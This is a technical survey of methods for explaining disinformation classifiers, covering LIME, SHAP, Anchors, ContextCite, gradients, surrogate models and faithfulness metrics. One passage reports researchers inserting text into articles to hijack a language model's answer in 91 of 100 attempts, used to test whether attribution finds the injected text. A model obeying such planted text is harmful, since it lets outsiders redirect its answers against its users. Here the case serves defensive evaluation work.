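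*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the result with a full proof. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee local accuracy or consistency.

In the example, the Shapley values happen to equal the weights from the simple linear fit, but the constants differ, and so do the predictions:

| Version of the post | Classifier score | Equal-weight linear fit | Sum of Shapley values |
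|---|---|---|---|
| Neither B nor C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one of B and C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Both B and C | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The Shapley values add up correctly for the whole post, as local accuracy requires, but they are off by 0.4 for the four versions with one insult. A publisher who saw "0.4" next to B might delete it and expect the score to drop to 0.5, but the score would stay at 0.9. The three properties make the division of credit fair in a precise sense, but the values can still be poor predictions of what an edit will do.

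Computing exact values means scoring every combination, so Lundberg and Lee proposed an approximation called Kernel SHAP. It is the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, with no complexity penalty and with the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

for a copy that keeps k of the M units, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of M. The weight is infinite for the complete article and for the empty one, which forces the fit to match both exactly. In a 30-sentence article, the 30 copies that lack a single sentence have a combined weight of 1, and so do the 30 copies that keep only one. The 155 million copies that keep exactly half have a combined weight of about 0.13. Kernel SHAP thus relies most on nearly complete and nearly empty copies, whereas LIME favours only the nearly complete ones.

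The uniqueness result also assumes a fixed way of removing text. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the expected score given only the units in S, and the software approximates this by deleting or masking the other units. Each way of removing text produces its own Shapley values, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Anchors

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who had earlier developed LIME, proposed explaining a verdict with a rule instead of a list of weights. Their example is a film review that reads "This movie is not bad." LIME might give "not" a positive weight, which would mislead anyone who applied it to "This movie is not good." The anchor is the rule that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the classifier will almost always call the review positive.

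Formally, a rule R is an anchor if it holds for the original text and

P(f(z) = f(x) | R holds for z) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly altered copy that keeps the words in the rule, f now stands for the verdict, and Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. The probability on the left is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the share of altered texts to which the rule applies, and among rules that are precise enough, the method prefers the one with the largest coverage. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one word at a time. It spends most of its classifier runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

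With a threshold of 0.5, the three-sentence post counts as disinformation whenever B or C is present. If the software removes each sentence outside the rule with probability 1/2, the empty rule and the rule "A is present" both have a precision of 0.75, while "B is present" and "C is present" both have a precision of 1. Anchors would return one of the last two. That rule would be correct, but the publisher would not learn from it that the other insult is also enough by itself, or that deleting only the named sentence would not change the classification.

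*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) examines how the standard Anchors code handles text. By default, the code replaces each word outside the rule with "UNK" (for "unknown") with probability 1/2, and it looks for the shortest rule because short rules tend to have large coverage. The paper analyses a version that checks every possible rule, applied to classifiers that use TF-IDF word weights. This version never includes a word that the classifier ignores. For linear classifiers, it picks the words whose coefficients are positive and largest when multiplied by a factor that favours rare words.

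They also found that a rule can leave out an important word because the word occurs too often. Anchors replaces each occurrence separately, while LIME removes all occurrences of a word together. If "regime" appears five times in a long article, at least one occurrence remains in 97% of the copies (1 − 1/2⁵). If one occurrence is enough for the classifier to give the same verdict, the verdict will stay the same in more than 95% of the copies, so Anchors could leave "regime" out of the rule even though the verdict depends on it.

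### ContextCite

Words are awkward units for a whole article, and ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) works mainly with sentences. It is designed to find which parts of a supplied text led a language model to write a particular statement. The method makes a few dozen copies of the text, removing each sentence with probability 1/2, and measures how probable the original statement still is with each copy. It then fits a linear model to these measurements with the Lasso, without proximity weights, and uses the coefficients as attributions.

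The linear model predicts the log-odds of the statement, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is its probability. It uses log-odds because they can take any value, as a sum of weights can, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For a classifier that ends in a sigmoid, the log-odds of the score are exactly z, the number the network computes just before the sigmoid.

ContextCite needs few copies because the Lasso assumes that only a few sentences matter. If k of d sentences are relevant, the number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to k × log d. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 copies were enough for an accurate fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two small language models on up to 1,000 examples each from three datasets, including summaries of news articles. Even with 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat attributions from attention weights, gradients, textual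 similarity and removing one sentence at a time. In a separate comparison, it identified more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few copies.

The researchers also tested ContextCite on cases where they knew what had caused the model's answer. They inserted text into articles to take over the answer, which worked in 91 of 100 attempts on Llama-3-8B. ContextCite ranked the inserted text as the most influential source in 90 of those 91 cases.

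ContextCite is easy to adapt to disinformation classifiers. For a fine-tuned encoder, the log-odds of the classifier score replace those of the statement. A prompted language model generates the verdict "fake" as a statement, so the method applies unchanged. But a tone-based verdict may depend a little on nearly every sentence of an article. The Lasso's assumption that only a few sentences matter would then fit poorly, and 32 copies might not be enough.

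Another problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement follows from the first, so if the first is held fixed, removing the birth year from the source text may not affect the second. Similarly, a verdict might follow so closely from the model's written reasoning that no sentence of the article seems to matter. To avoid this, one could also attribute the reasoning to sentences in the article, or let the model write new reasoning for each altered copy of the article.

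### Gradients and attention weights

Anyone with access to the network's internals can use gradient methods instead of rerunning it on hundreds of copies. These methods calculate how much the score would change if each token's vector changed very slightly. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes two basic versions. Saliency combines the gradient into one number per token, and input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the token's vector. Both need only one backward pass through the network, but they measure the effect of a tiny change rather than a deletion. If the score has levelled off because either of two insults is enough on its own, the gradient can be close to zero for both, which is the same failure as removing one sentence at a time.

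Integrated gradients reduce this problem by starting from an empty text and moving in small steps towards the real one. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each token's vector. The path passes through points where neither insult is fully present, so the method can assign credit to both.

Attention weights are even easier to obtain, since the network already computes them, but researchers have disputed for years whether they explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often don't correlate with gradient measures of importance. They also constructed very different weights that led to equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to see why either set should count as the reason for a prediction.

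Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just its attention weights. One of their four proposed tests reuses attention weights in a simpler model. The artificial weights performed poorly there, which suggests that the learned weights had captured something useful about the text. Both teams worked largely with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word and typically has a single attention layer. A transformer mixes tokens over many layers, so by the later layers the vector at "regime" no longer represents only that word.

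Other evidence is mixed too. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that the words with the highest attention usually affect the output more than those with the lowest, but that one often has to remove many words before the decision changes. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, average attention performed almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side of the debate over attention as an explanation has definitive theoretical support.

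Researchers have also tried to correct for the mixing between layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names two standard methods for transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to trace information back to the original tokens. Relevance propagation passes the score backwards through attention and the other components, keeping the total constant at each layer. Rollout ignores everything outside the attention tables, so relevance propagation seems the better choice. Neither method is available for a classifier that someone else runs, so removing text is the only option there.

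### Choices that change the result

Two people can apply the same method to the same article and get different explanations, because the method leaves several choices open.

One choice is whether to remove words or sentences. Words give a more precise explanation, but an 875-token article has hundreds of them, and their effects depend strongly on one another. For example, removing "not" from "not bad" reverses its meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attributions predicted the effect of removals less accurately for words than for sentences, and suggest that these dependencies may be part of the reason. Sentences require fewer altered copies of the article and are easier for an editor to assess, but a sentence-level explanation can't separate an insult from the name of an outlet next to it. One could start with sentences and then apply a word-level method within the highest-ranking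 ones.

One must also choose how to remove the text. Deletion is simple but can change the meaning of the surrounding sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John. Placeholders such as "UNK" keep the other words in position, but they produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may react to the placeholders themselves.

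The two alternatives in Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation of an open-source explanation library, are to replace a word with a similar one or to let a language model fill the gap. Both produce more natural text, but a replacement is useful only if it removes the property being tested. If the software replaces "puppet" with "stooge", the insult is still there, and the score may stay high because of it.

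Using more copies makes the result more stable. LIME and Kernel SHAP choose their copies at random, so a second run can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) notes that both methods are still widely used and still vary noticeably between runs unless they use more copies. A simple precaution is to run the method several times and show only passages that rank highly each time. This doesn't correct a poor choice of units or replacement, which causes the same errors in every run.

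Whether to explain the probability or the log-odds depends on the purpose. Suppose that removing one sentence lowers an article's score from 0.999 to 0.99, and removing a sentence from another article lowers its score from 0.6 to 0.4. The first change is much smaller than the second in probability (0.009 versus 0.2) but larger in log-odds (2.3 versus 0.8). Log-odds are better for studying what the network responds to, because the sigmoid squeezes differences between high scores. A publisher who wants to know what pushed an article over the threshold will care more about the second change.

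Log-odds don't solve the problem of overlapping passages. In the three-sentence example, they replace the impossible prediction of 1.1 with one that converts back to a probability of 0.96. But R² stays at 0.67, because the classifier still has only two different outputs and a sum of weights can't reproduce their pattern.

The last choice is how to handle text beyond the classifier's input limit. This text can't have influenced the score, but an attribution tool can give it credit by mistake. If the tool deletes sentences from the full article and then cuts the copy to, say, 500 tokens, later sentences move into the freed space, and the classifier scores text that wasn't in its original input. The software should cut the article before altering it. It should also mark the unread part as unread in the display, because a reader would otherwise take an unhighlighted ending to mean that the classifier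 had found nothing suspicious there.

### An early test on fake headlines

Szczepański, Pawlicki and colleagues (2021), in *New explainability method for BERT-based model in fake news detection*, attached LIME and Anchors to an existing kind of detector without changing it. The detector used DistilBERT, a smaller version of the transformer BERT, with a few extra layers that they trained on news headlines. The collection of nearly 45,000 headlines combined genuine ones from Reuters with fake ones from another public collection. The classifier was 98% accurate. Its 59-token input limit was long enough for a headline, so truncation was hardly an issue.

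One of the fake headlines was "FBI NEW YORK FIELD OFFICE Just Gave A Wake Up Call To Hillary Clinton", which scored 0.97. LIME, with 5,000 altered copies, gave these weights to the top five words:

| Word | LIME weight towards "fake" |
|---|---|
| Gave | +0.28 |
| Just | +0.25 |
| A | +0.23 |
| Hillary | +0.21 |
| Clinton | +0.17 |

"Just Gave A" is a believable sign of clickbait, and the name probably reflects how often Clinton appeared in fake stories of the time. But the five weights add up to 1.14, so if they were literally correct, removing all five words would lower the score from 0.97 to −0.17, which is impossible. The words must overlap or interact, as B and C do in the example, so none of the weights reliably predicts the effect of deleting its word.

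Anchors found no rule for this headline. Szczepański and colleagues report that this was very common for headlines the classifier labeled fake, and they consider it a limitation of the method. But the lack of a rule may be informative. They used the Alibi library, which Seldon maintains. Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an empty rule means the label almost always stays the same whatever the software changes. If that happened here, the classifier would still have labeled the headline fake with about half of its words replaced by "UNK".

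That is hard to reconcile with LIME's large weights, unless deleting words and replacing them with "UNK" have very different effects. The mismatch is reversed for the genuine headline "Turkey-backed rebels in Syria put IS jihadists through rehab". No LIME weight was larger than 0.02, so deleting any one word seemed to matter little, yet the Anchors rule had to include "rehab", "Turkey" and "through" to guarantee the verdict "real". Both results would make sense if the string "UNK" itself pushed this classifier towards "fake".

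A third headline, "Trump looms behind both Obama and Haley speeches", fits this explanation less well. It was genuine, but the classifier labelled it fake with a score of 0.58, and Anchors did find a rule, "and" plus "Obama", with a precision of 0.96. Scoring a headline made up entirely of "UNK" would be an easy way to check the explanation, but Szczepański and colleagues don't report doing this.

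They recommend using more than one method because LIME and Anchors tend to highlight different patterns. They treat agreement between the two, as on "Turkey", as a strong sign that a word matters. Agreement is some evidence, but both methods alter text in unnatural ways and could produce the same error. When the methods disagree, it is worth checking whether the cause is the form of the explanation or the way each tool removes words.

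In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) compared LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on the same news collection, using full articles of up to 750 tokens. They tested two older kinds of network, recurrent and convolutional, the second of which detects short word patterns. They judged the methods mainly by how the classifier's score changed when they blanked out the highest-ranked words. SHAP did best on the recurrent network, and integrated gradients did best on the convolutional one. They conclude that no method is best for every classifier, and they leave transformers for future work.

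Whole articles are much harder to sample well than headlines. The 14-word Clinton headline has 16,384 possible versions, and 5,000 samples can cover a good part of them. For articles of up to 750 tokens, Siwek and colleagues used about 1,000 altered copies for LIME and only 100 for SHAP. With fewer copies than words, the SHAP values of individual words can only be rough estimates.

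## Training a small readable model on many articles

LIME, SHAP and related methods explain a classifier's output on one article at a time. To find out how the classifier treats a year of political news, one could run these methods on thousands of articles and look for patterns, but training one small readable model on the whole collection is often simpler.

A small readable model can either imitate the classifier or replace it. An imitator learns from the classifier's scores and describes the classifier, so it is a global surrogate as defined earlier. A replacement learns from the original labels and decides which articles to flag. Both might produce the same kind of list of weighted words. Researchers must check whether an imitator's list accurately describes the classifier. A replacement's list automatically describes the replacement accurately, so they need to check instead whether the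 replacement is accurate enough to use.

### Fitting an imitator

The first step is to run the classifier on a large, varied collection of articles, which don't need labels, and record its scores. The classifier's own training data is a poor choice because a good classifier's predictions there almost always match the labels. Even on its test set of war articles, RoBERTa's predictions matched the labels 99.7% of the time. A small model trained to imitate such predictions would have nearly the same training data as CATS, which learned from the labels, so it might also model the labels rather than the classifier.

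The classifier's scores are more informative than its verdicts, since 0.6 and 0.99 both count as "propaganda" at a threshold of 0.5. Including articles on unfamiliar topics and from unfamiliar outlets also helps, because the classifier makes more mistakes on them.

Next, one chooses the readable inputs, such as words, counts of stylistic features, persuasion techniques or similarity to example sentences. The imitator can only describe the classifier in terms of these inputs. If they are all punctuation counts, it can't show that the classifier reacts to the spelling "Kiev", and it may instead give weight to a punctuation habit that tends to occur in the same articles. Persuasion techniques add another source of error, because another model usually has to detect them. The best models in Creanga and colleagues' comparison had F1 scores of only about 63 (out of 100) on this task, and their errors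 would carry over to the imitator.

The third step is to fit a simple model. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, usually to predict the log-odds of the score. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and a rule list checks conditions in order, for example "if the article contains 'regime' and has no quotation marks, predict 0.9". Trees and rule lists can represent that either of two insults is enough for a high score, which a weighted sum can't do exactly, but they become hard to read as they grow.

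Finally, one measures fidelity on articles that played no part in the fitting. For verdicts, this can be the share on which the two models agree. For scores, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²

where sᵢ is the classifier's score for article i, ŝᵢ is the imitator's prediction of it, and s̄ is the classifier's average score. An R² of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means that the imitator does no better than predicting the average every time.

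### From saving computation to auditing

Engineers first trained models on other models' outputs to save computation. They ran unlabelled examples through a large "teacher" model and trained a faster "student" to reproduce the results, a process called distillation. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues used the term for compressing a group of neural networks into one. That student was still a neural network, but distillation can also be used to explain the teacher when the student is simple enough to read.

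Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, used it to audit risk scores in policing, criminal justice and lending. They assumed that an auditor has a table of people with their scores and actual outcomes but can't query the scoring model. From this table, they trained two readable models of the same type, one to predict the scores and one to predict the outcomes. Each has the form

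g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is the prediction, g is a function that sets its scale, and each hᵢ is a curve showing how the prediction changes with one feature. The hᵢⱼ terms cover pairs of features. Because the parts simply add up, an auditor can subtract one model's curve for age, say, from the other's and see where they differ.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object and one point each for two other signs. The imitating model recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

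A test on Chicago police data is more relevant to disinformation classifiers. The data had 16 features, and the police said their risk score used only eight. The model trained to imitate the score used only those eight, but the model trained on outcomes also used the other eight, which included race and sex. Anyone who took the outcome model as an explanation of the police score would have wrongly concluded that the score used race.

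The same comparison would work for disinformation, with one weighted word list fitted to the classifier's scores and another to the labels of the same articles. If "Kiev" had a large weight in the label list and almost none in the score list, the spelling would predict the label, but the classifier would not appear to use it. A word with a large weight only in the score list would suggest that the classifier had learned something these labels don't support.

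Such differences still need follow-up. When Tan and colleagues audited COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, their two models differed on race, gender and the youngest defendants. They list several possible causes, including too few examples and features missing from the data, and acknowledge that they can't tell from the comparison which cause is right.

They did devise a test for missing features. If a scoring model uses information that helps predict outcomes but that the auditor lacks, both of the auditor's models should tend to make large errors on the same cases. The test suggested that the public COMPAS data lacked at least one important feature. A word list would probably fail this test too, since a transformer also has access to word order and context.

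### How much readable features can reproduce

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) measured how well readable features can imitate a transformer. They studied DeBERTa encoders that grade school essays, a type of model that researchers also use to detect propaganda. They had about 12,700 essays for each of three writing tasks. For each task, they trained one model to grade "Expression" and another to grade "Conventions" (grammar and mechanics), for a total of six models.

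They then described every essay with 61 features, such as sentence length, vocabulary, punctuation problems and word overlap between neighbouring sentences, and tried to reproduce the DeBERTa scores in four ways:

| Readable description | R² across the six models | Essays used to measure R² |
|---|---|---|
| Six groups of features based on writing theory | 0.33–0.57 | Same as for fitting |
| Groups of features that correlate with each other | 0.26–0.55 | Same as for fitting |
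| Up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 | Same as for fitting |
| Random forest using the individual features | 0.81–0.95 | Held-out 20% |

The random forest did best for every model, even though it was the only method tested on essays outside its training data. The groups based on writing theory would have been the easiest to explain to a teacher, but they didn't capture roughly half of the DeBERTa models' behavior.

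The forest isn't readable either, because it has 100 trees, each up to ten questions deep. Hemenway and Wolfe used SHAP to explain it, so their results are two steps away from DeBERTa. They also can't tell whether the forest did better because it captures interactions or because it kept the features separate instead of averaging them into groups. A linear model with all 61 features would help answer this, but they don't report one. If it did nearly as well as the forest, there would be little reason to use the less readable model.

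"Cohesion strength" was the most important feature for all six models. It combines word overlap with the number of sentences, so essay length may be part of the reason, as it probably was for the French XGBoost model in the Ukraine study. For Conventions, features that a researcher had matched to the grading rubric accounted for only 12–18% of the importance of the top 15 features.

One explanation is that DeBERTa graded grammar partly by how long and coherent an essay was. But the grammar features were also crude. The grammar check, for example, covered only certain subject–verb agreement errors, so DeBERTa could have picked up real mistakes that the imitator couldn't represent. The same ambiguity would arise if an imitator based on persuasion techniques gave those techniques little weight.

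A high R² can also hide a rare but serious fault. Suppose half of a classifier's scores are 0.05 and half are 0.95, and that 1% of articles score 0.95 instead of 0.05 only because the text names a certain outlet. An imitator that ignored the outlet's name but reproduced every other score would still have an R² of 0.96, but the publisher of those articles couldn't learn from it why they scored 0.95.

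### Imitating with example sentences or equations

People may find it easier to judge a sentence by comparing it with a similar one than by looking at counts and weights. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) introduces ProtoSurE, an imitator based on this idea. ProtoSurE learns a set of prototypes, which are vectors that represent typical kinds of sentence, and shows each one as the closest training sentence. To classify a text, it measures how similar each sentence is to each prototype, multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds up the results.

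In Wei and colleagues' example, a hotel review praises the spotless room, the helpful staff and the breakfast. The sentence about the room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 towards "positive", so the sentence contributes 0.87. The other two sentences contribute 0.70 and 0.45, which brings the total for "positive" to 2.02, compared with 0.45 for "negative". For the arms article, ProtoSurE might match the "puppet regime" sentence to an insult from another propaganda article.

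ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the language model it was imitating 89.6% of the time on average, across film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia topics and consumer complaints. It agreed with one Llama model on only 70% of encyclopedia entries, but with a Qwen model on 98.6% of hotel reviews. It needs little data, since 128 hotel reviews were enough for 96.5% agreement with a larger Llama model. But any good sentiment classifier would probably agree with Llama about most hotel reviews, and the study didn't include disinformation.

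The sum determines ProtoSurE's verdict, so the explanation covers every step after the similarities are computed. But the neural encoder that computes them isn't readable. The sentence "The minister denied leading a puppet regime" might get a high similarity to an insult prototype, and the display wouldn't show why. ProtoSurE also generally imitated the classifier better with more prototypes, up to the 4,000 that Wei and colleagues tried, which is far too many to read through.

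Besides measuring agreement, Wei and colleagues removed the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest and reran the language model. This lowered the model's confidence in its answer by about 0.19 on average for the open models, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients, the next-best method. For GPT-4o-mini on hotel reviews, the drop was 0.005. The other methods did no better there, so the remaining sentences may have been enough to determine the answer.

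Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Equations*, offer explicit formulas instead. They used genetic programming, which starts with random equations and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. The inputs came from ModernBERT, a text encoder that had not been trained for the task. They call the equations surrogates, but they fitted them to the datasets' labels, not to another classifier's outputs, so the equations really replace a classifier's last layer.

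These equations are also less readable than they look. The one for the sentiment of film reviews uses only 31 of the encoder's 768 numbers and has an F1 score of 0.979, but its inputs have names like d687 and d112. A reader can see that raising d687 and raising d112 push the result in opposite directions, but not what either number means in the text. So although the equation determines the verdict, a fact-checker couldn't use it. Khorshidi and colleagues acknowledge that linking the numbers back to words would take a further attribution method.

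### Why agreement on verdicts is weak evidence

CATS and RoBERTa must agree on most articles because both are accurate. In a two-class test, two models disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. RoBERTa was wrong on 0.3% of the English test articles and CATS on 4.7%. They would disagree on 5.0% of the articles if they never made the same mistake, and on 4.4% if CATS repeated all of RoBERTa's mistakes. Assuming both were tested on the same articles, their agreement must therefore be between 95.0% and 95.6%.

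This range depends only on the two accuracies, so it would be the same if CATS relied entirely on insults and RoBERTa entirely on outlet names. On about 422 test articles, CATS makes 20 errors and RoBERTa makes one. The two models agree on 403 articles if CATS also misclassifies the article that RoBERTa gets wrong, and on 401 if it doesn't. Measuring their agreement would therefore only show a researcher whether CATS misclassified that article.

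One can correct for accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the agreement one would expect from two models with accuracies a and b whose errors are unrelated:

c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For RoBERTa and CATS, this is 95.03%. Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced to compare image classifiers with people, measures how far the observed agreement c_obs exceeds this value:

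κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means the models share no more errors than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same articles. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ can't be high when two models differ substantially in accuracy. For RoBERTa and CATS, κ has to be between about −0.01 and 0.12 whatever the models rely on, so correcting for chance can't help much here.

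Agreement is even less informative when the classifier rarely flags anything. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *X-FEMR*, trained imitators of a model that predicts from hospital records whether a patient will need intensive care. The version that learned from the model's probabilities had an accuracy of 99.6% but a recall of zero. It found none of the positive cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have done just as well. For their explanations, Huang and colleagues used a version that learned from the model's yes-or-no predictions, but its recall was only 0.25. An imitator of a classifier that flags 1% of news articles could have the same problem, so researchers should report agreement separately for flagged and unflagged articles.

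Even an imitator that agreed with the classifier on every article could reach its answers differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this gap between fidelity and faithfulness the "proxy fidelity problem". It mainly discusses tools that rebuild a network's internal activity from simpler parts, but the argument also applies to word lists. The classifier may use a cue that the imitator lacks, so an auditor who finds no outlet names in the imitator can't conclude that the classifier ignores them.

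### Better tests of an imitator

Agreement with the classifier is a better test of imitation on the articles the classifier gets wrong, because only a small model trained to imitate it has been trained to repeat its errors. On the other articles, a small model that predicts the true labels well will give the same answers as a good imitator.

Testing whether the imitator repeats the classifier's errors requires a test set with plenty of errors and a baseline for comparison. Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors on 2,000 articles, and the imitator repeats 160 of them. Some of that overlap may come from articles that are hard for almost any model to classify correctly. To check, one could follow Tan and colleagues and train a second small model of the same type on the labels instead of the classifier's outputs. If the second model repeated only 60 of the errors, the imitator would have learned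 a good deal about this particular classifier, but if it repeated 150, the imitator would have added very little.

Editing articles can separate cues that usually occur together. Suppose the classifier and the imitator both give the arms article a score of about 0.9, but deleting "puppet regime" lowers the classifier's score to 0.3 and the imitator's only to 0.85. The two models then agreed on the original for different reasons. To test for reliance on the outlet, one could add insults to articles from the regular press and remove outlet names from the propaganda. The imitator should predict both the classifier's verdict and how much each edit changes its score.

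Articles from unfamiliar outlets are a third test. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) examined neural networks simplified by compressing their internal representations. The simplified models behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of data but less so on unfamiliar kinds, such as programming languages not seen in training. The originals often performed better on the new data.

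These simplified models kept part of the original network, which gave them a big advantage over a word list. A model built from scratch to imitate the classifier could easily do worse. Anyone who builds one should therefore report its fidelity on new outlets alongside its fidelity on familiar ones, especially if people will use it to explain decisions about newly created sites.

### Replacing the classifier with readable rules

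A readable model that replaces the classifier avoids the problem of fidelity because it has no other model to imitate. One option is a Tsetlin machine, which classifies text by combining the votes of simple logical rules. *Explainable Tsetlin Machine framework for fake news detection with credibility score assessment* (Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao, 2021) applies this method to news.

The machine reduces an article to a list of which vocabulary words it contains. Its rules, called clauses, join conditions with "and", such as "'puppet' is present and 'committee' is absent". Half of the clauses vote for a class and the other half vote against it. In the simplest version, the verdict depends on

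v = Σ C⁺ⱼ − Σ C⁻ⱼ

where each C is 1 if all of the clause's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If v is zero or more, the article belongs to the class. Bhattarai and colleagues used two such machines, one for true news and one for fake news, and chose the class with more votes.

Training decides which conditions go into each clause. Every possible condition has a counter that rewards and penalties move up or down. The clause includes the condition if the counter is on one side of a midpoint and excludes it if the counter is on the other. One kind of feedback makes clauses fit common patterns in their own class. In Bhattarai and colleagues' example, a clause requiring "build", "wall" and "years" matches a true story about how long a border wall would take, so training adds "take" and "U.S-Mexico", which are also in the story. Another kind adds conditions that stop a clause from matching articles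 in the wrong class.

Clauses can handle the overlapping insults that caused trouble for weighted sums. Suppose a post should count as fake if it contains "puppet", "traitors" or both. One clause could vote for "fake" if "puppet" is present, and a second could do so if "traitors" is present but "puppet" is absent. A third could vote against "fake" if both words are absent. The total is 1 if the post contains either insult and −1 if it contains neither. One can also work out exactly what an edit will do. If both words are present, deleting "puppet" turns off the first clause and turns on the second, so the verdict stays the same.

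Bhattarai and colleagues tested the method on 954 political articles that PolitiFact had checked and 20,233 entertainment articles from GossipCop. They report better F1 scores than the transformers BERT and XLNet but slightly lower accuracy. The votes can also produce a score:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(v_F − v_T)))

where v_F and v_T are the votes for fake and true news, and k sets how steep the curve is. With k at 0.012, votes of 43 and −47 give about 0.74, and votes of 124 and −177 give 0.97. Bhattarai and colleagues call this a credibility score, which is confusing because a higher value means that the article looks more clearly fake.

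As with CATS, the explanation accounts for the whole decision, because the clauses fully determine the verdict. But a complete explanation can still be too long to read. The vocabulary for the political articles has 20,000 words, which gives 40,000 possible conditions, and many of these may concern words that are absent. A publisher would probably find the absence of "committee" an odd reason, even a partial one, for calling an article fake.

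Bhattarai and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words before passing the text to the Tsetlin machine, which ignores word order, so information such as who called whom a puppet is lost. The machine can also learn shortcuts, such as a clause that depends on an outlet's name. An auditor can at least search the clauses for the name, which isn't possible with a transformer's weights.

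### A profile that accompanies the verdict

Luo and colleagues' system, ExTax, explains its verdicts with a profile of 17 numbers. Six describe persuasion strategies, such as attacks on reputation and simplification. Five describe appeals to fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness. The other six describe the roles people or institutions play in the story, such as "Overt Aggressors" or "Marginalized Sufferers". For an article mocking Donald Trump's New Year's Eve message, the profile included attack on reputation, anger and "Institutional Toxins", a category for corrupt or incompetent actors.

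No existing dataset had all of these labels, so Luo and colleagues asked four language models whether each category was present. They combined the answers as

y = p(1 − αH) + 0.5αH

where p is the share of models that answered yes, H measures their disagreement from 0 to 1, and α is about 0.19. If all four say yes, the target is 1. If three do, it is 0.71 instead of 0.75, because the formula moves disputed labels towards 0.5. Small networks on top of RoBERTa then learned to predict the 17 targets.

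Such a profile doesn't determine the verdict by itself, though it looks like a set of reasons. The final stage of ExTax also receives features of every token in the article. Luo and colleagues compress these features to 17 numbers too, but nothing in the training requires those numbers to represent anger or any other category. Two articles with identical profiles could therefore get different verdicts, for instance because one names an unreliable outlet.

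Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest that the profile has limited influence on the verdict. They trained it separately on each language model's answers. With GPT-5 mini's answers, the predicted profile matched its targets with an F1 score of 0.50, and the final verdicts scored 0.826. With Grok's answers, the profile's F1 score was only 0.26, yet the verdicts scored slightly higher, at 0.838. If the verdict depended heavily on an accurate profile, the less accurate one would probably have lowered the verdict score.

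Changing only the final stage, which includes a few extra learned vectors with no readable meaning, had a large effect. With one of these vectors, ExTax caught 52% of the disinformation, and with three it caught 81%, but the share of reliable texts it classified correctly fell from 96% to 88%. These figures come from a single training run, so the exact differences may not hold, but they show that the same kind of profile can receive very different verdicts.

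The profile may still help a fact-checker as a description of the article. One could make it the basis of the decision by feeding only the 17 numbers into a small linear model or decision tree. An editor could then see that, say, "Anger" had added 0.8 to the log-odds, and how much lowering it would change the verdict. Luo and colleagues don't report a version like this, so it is unclear how much accuracy it would lose. RoBERTa would still produce the 17 numbers, so finding out which words it had counted as anger would require the methods for single articles.

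## Testing whether the marked passages drove the decision

One can test the marks on an article by running the classifier again with parts of the text removed, whether the marks came from LIME, CATS or a language model's own rationale. If the marked passages drove the score, it should fall when they are removed and stay high when only they remain.

### Removing the marked passages, or everything else

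DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two checks into standard measures. Let f(x) be the classifier's confidence in its own verdict on article x, and let r be the marked passages. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is awkward because a score near zero means the marked passages are sufficient.

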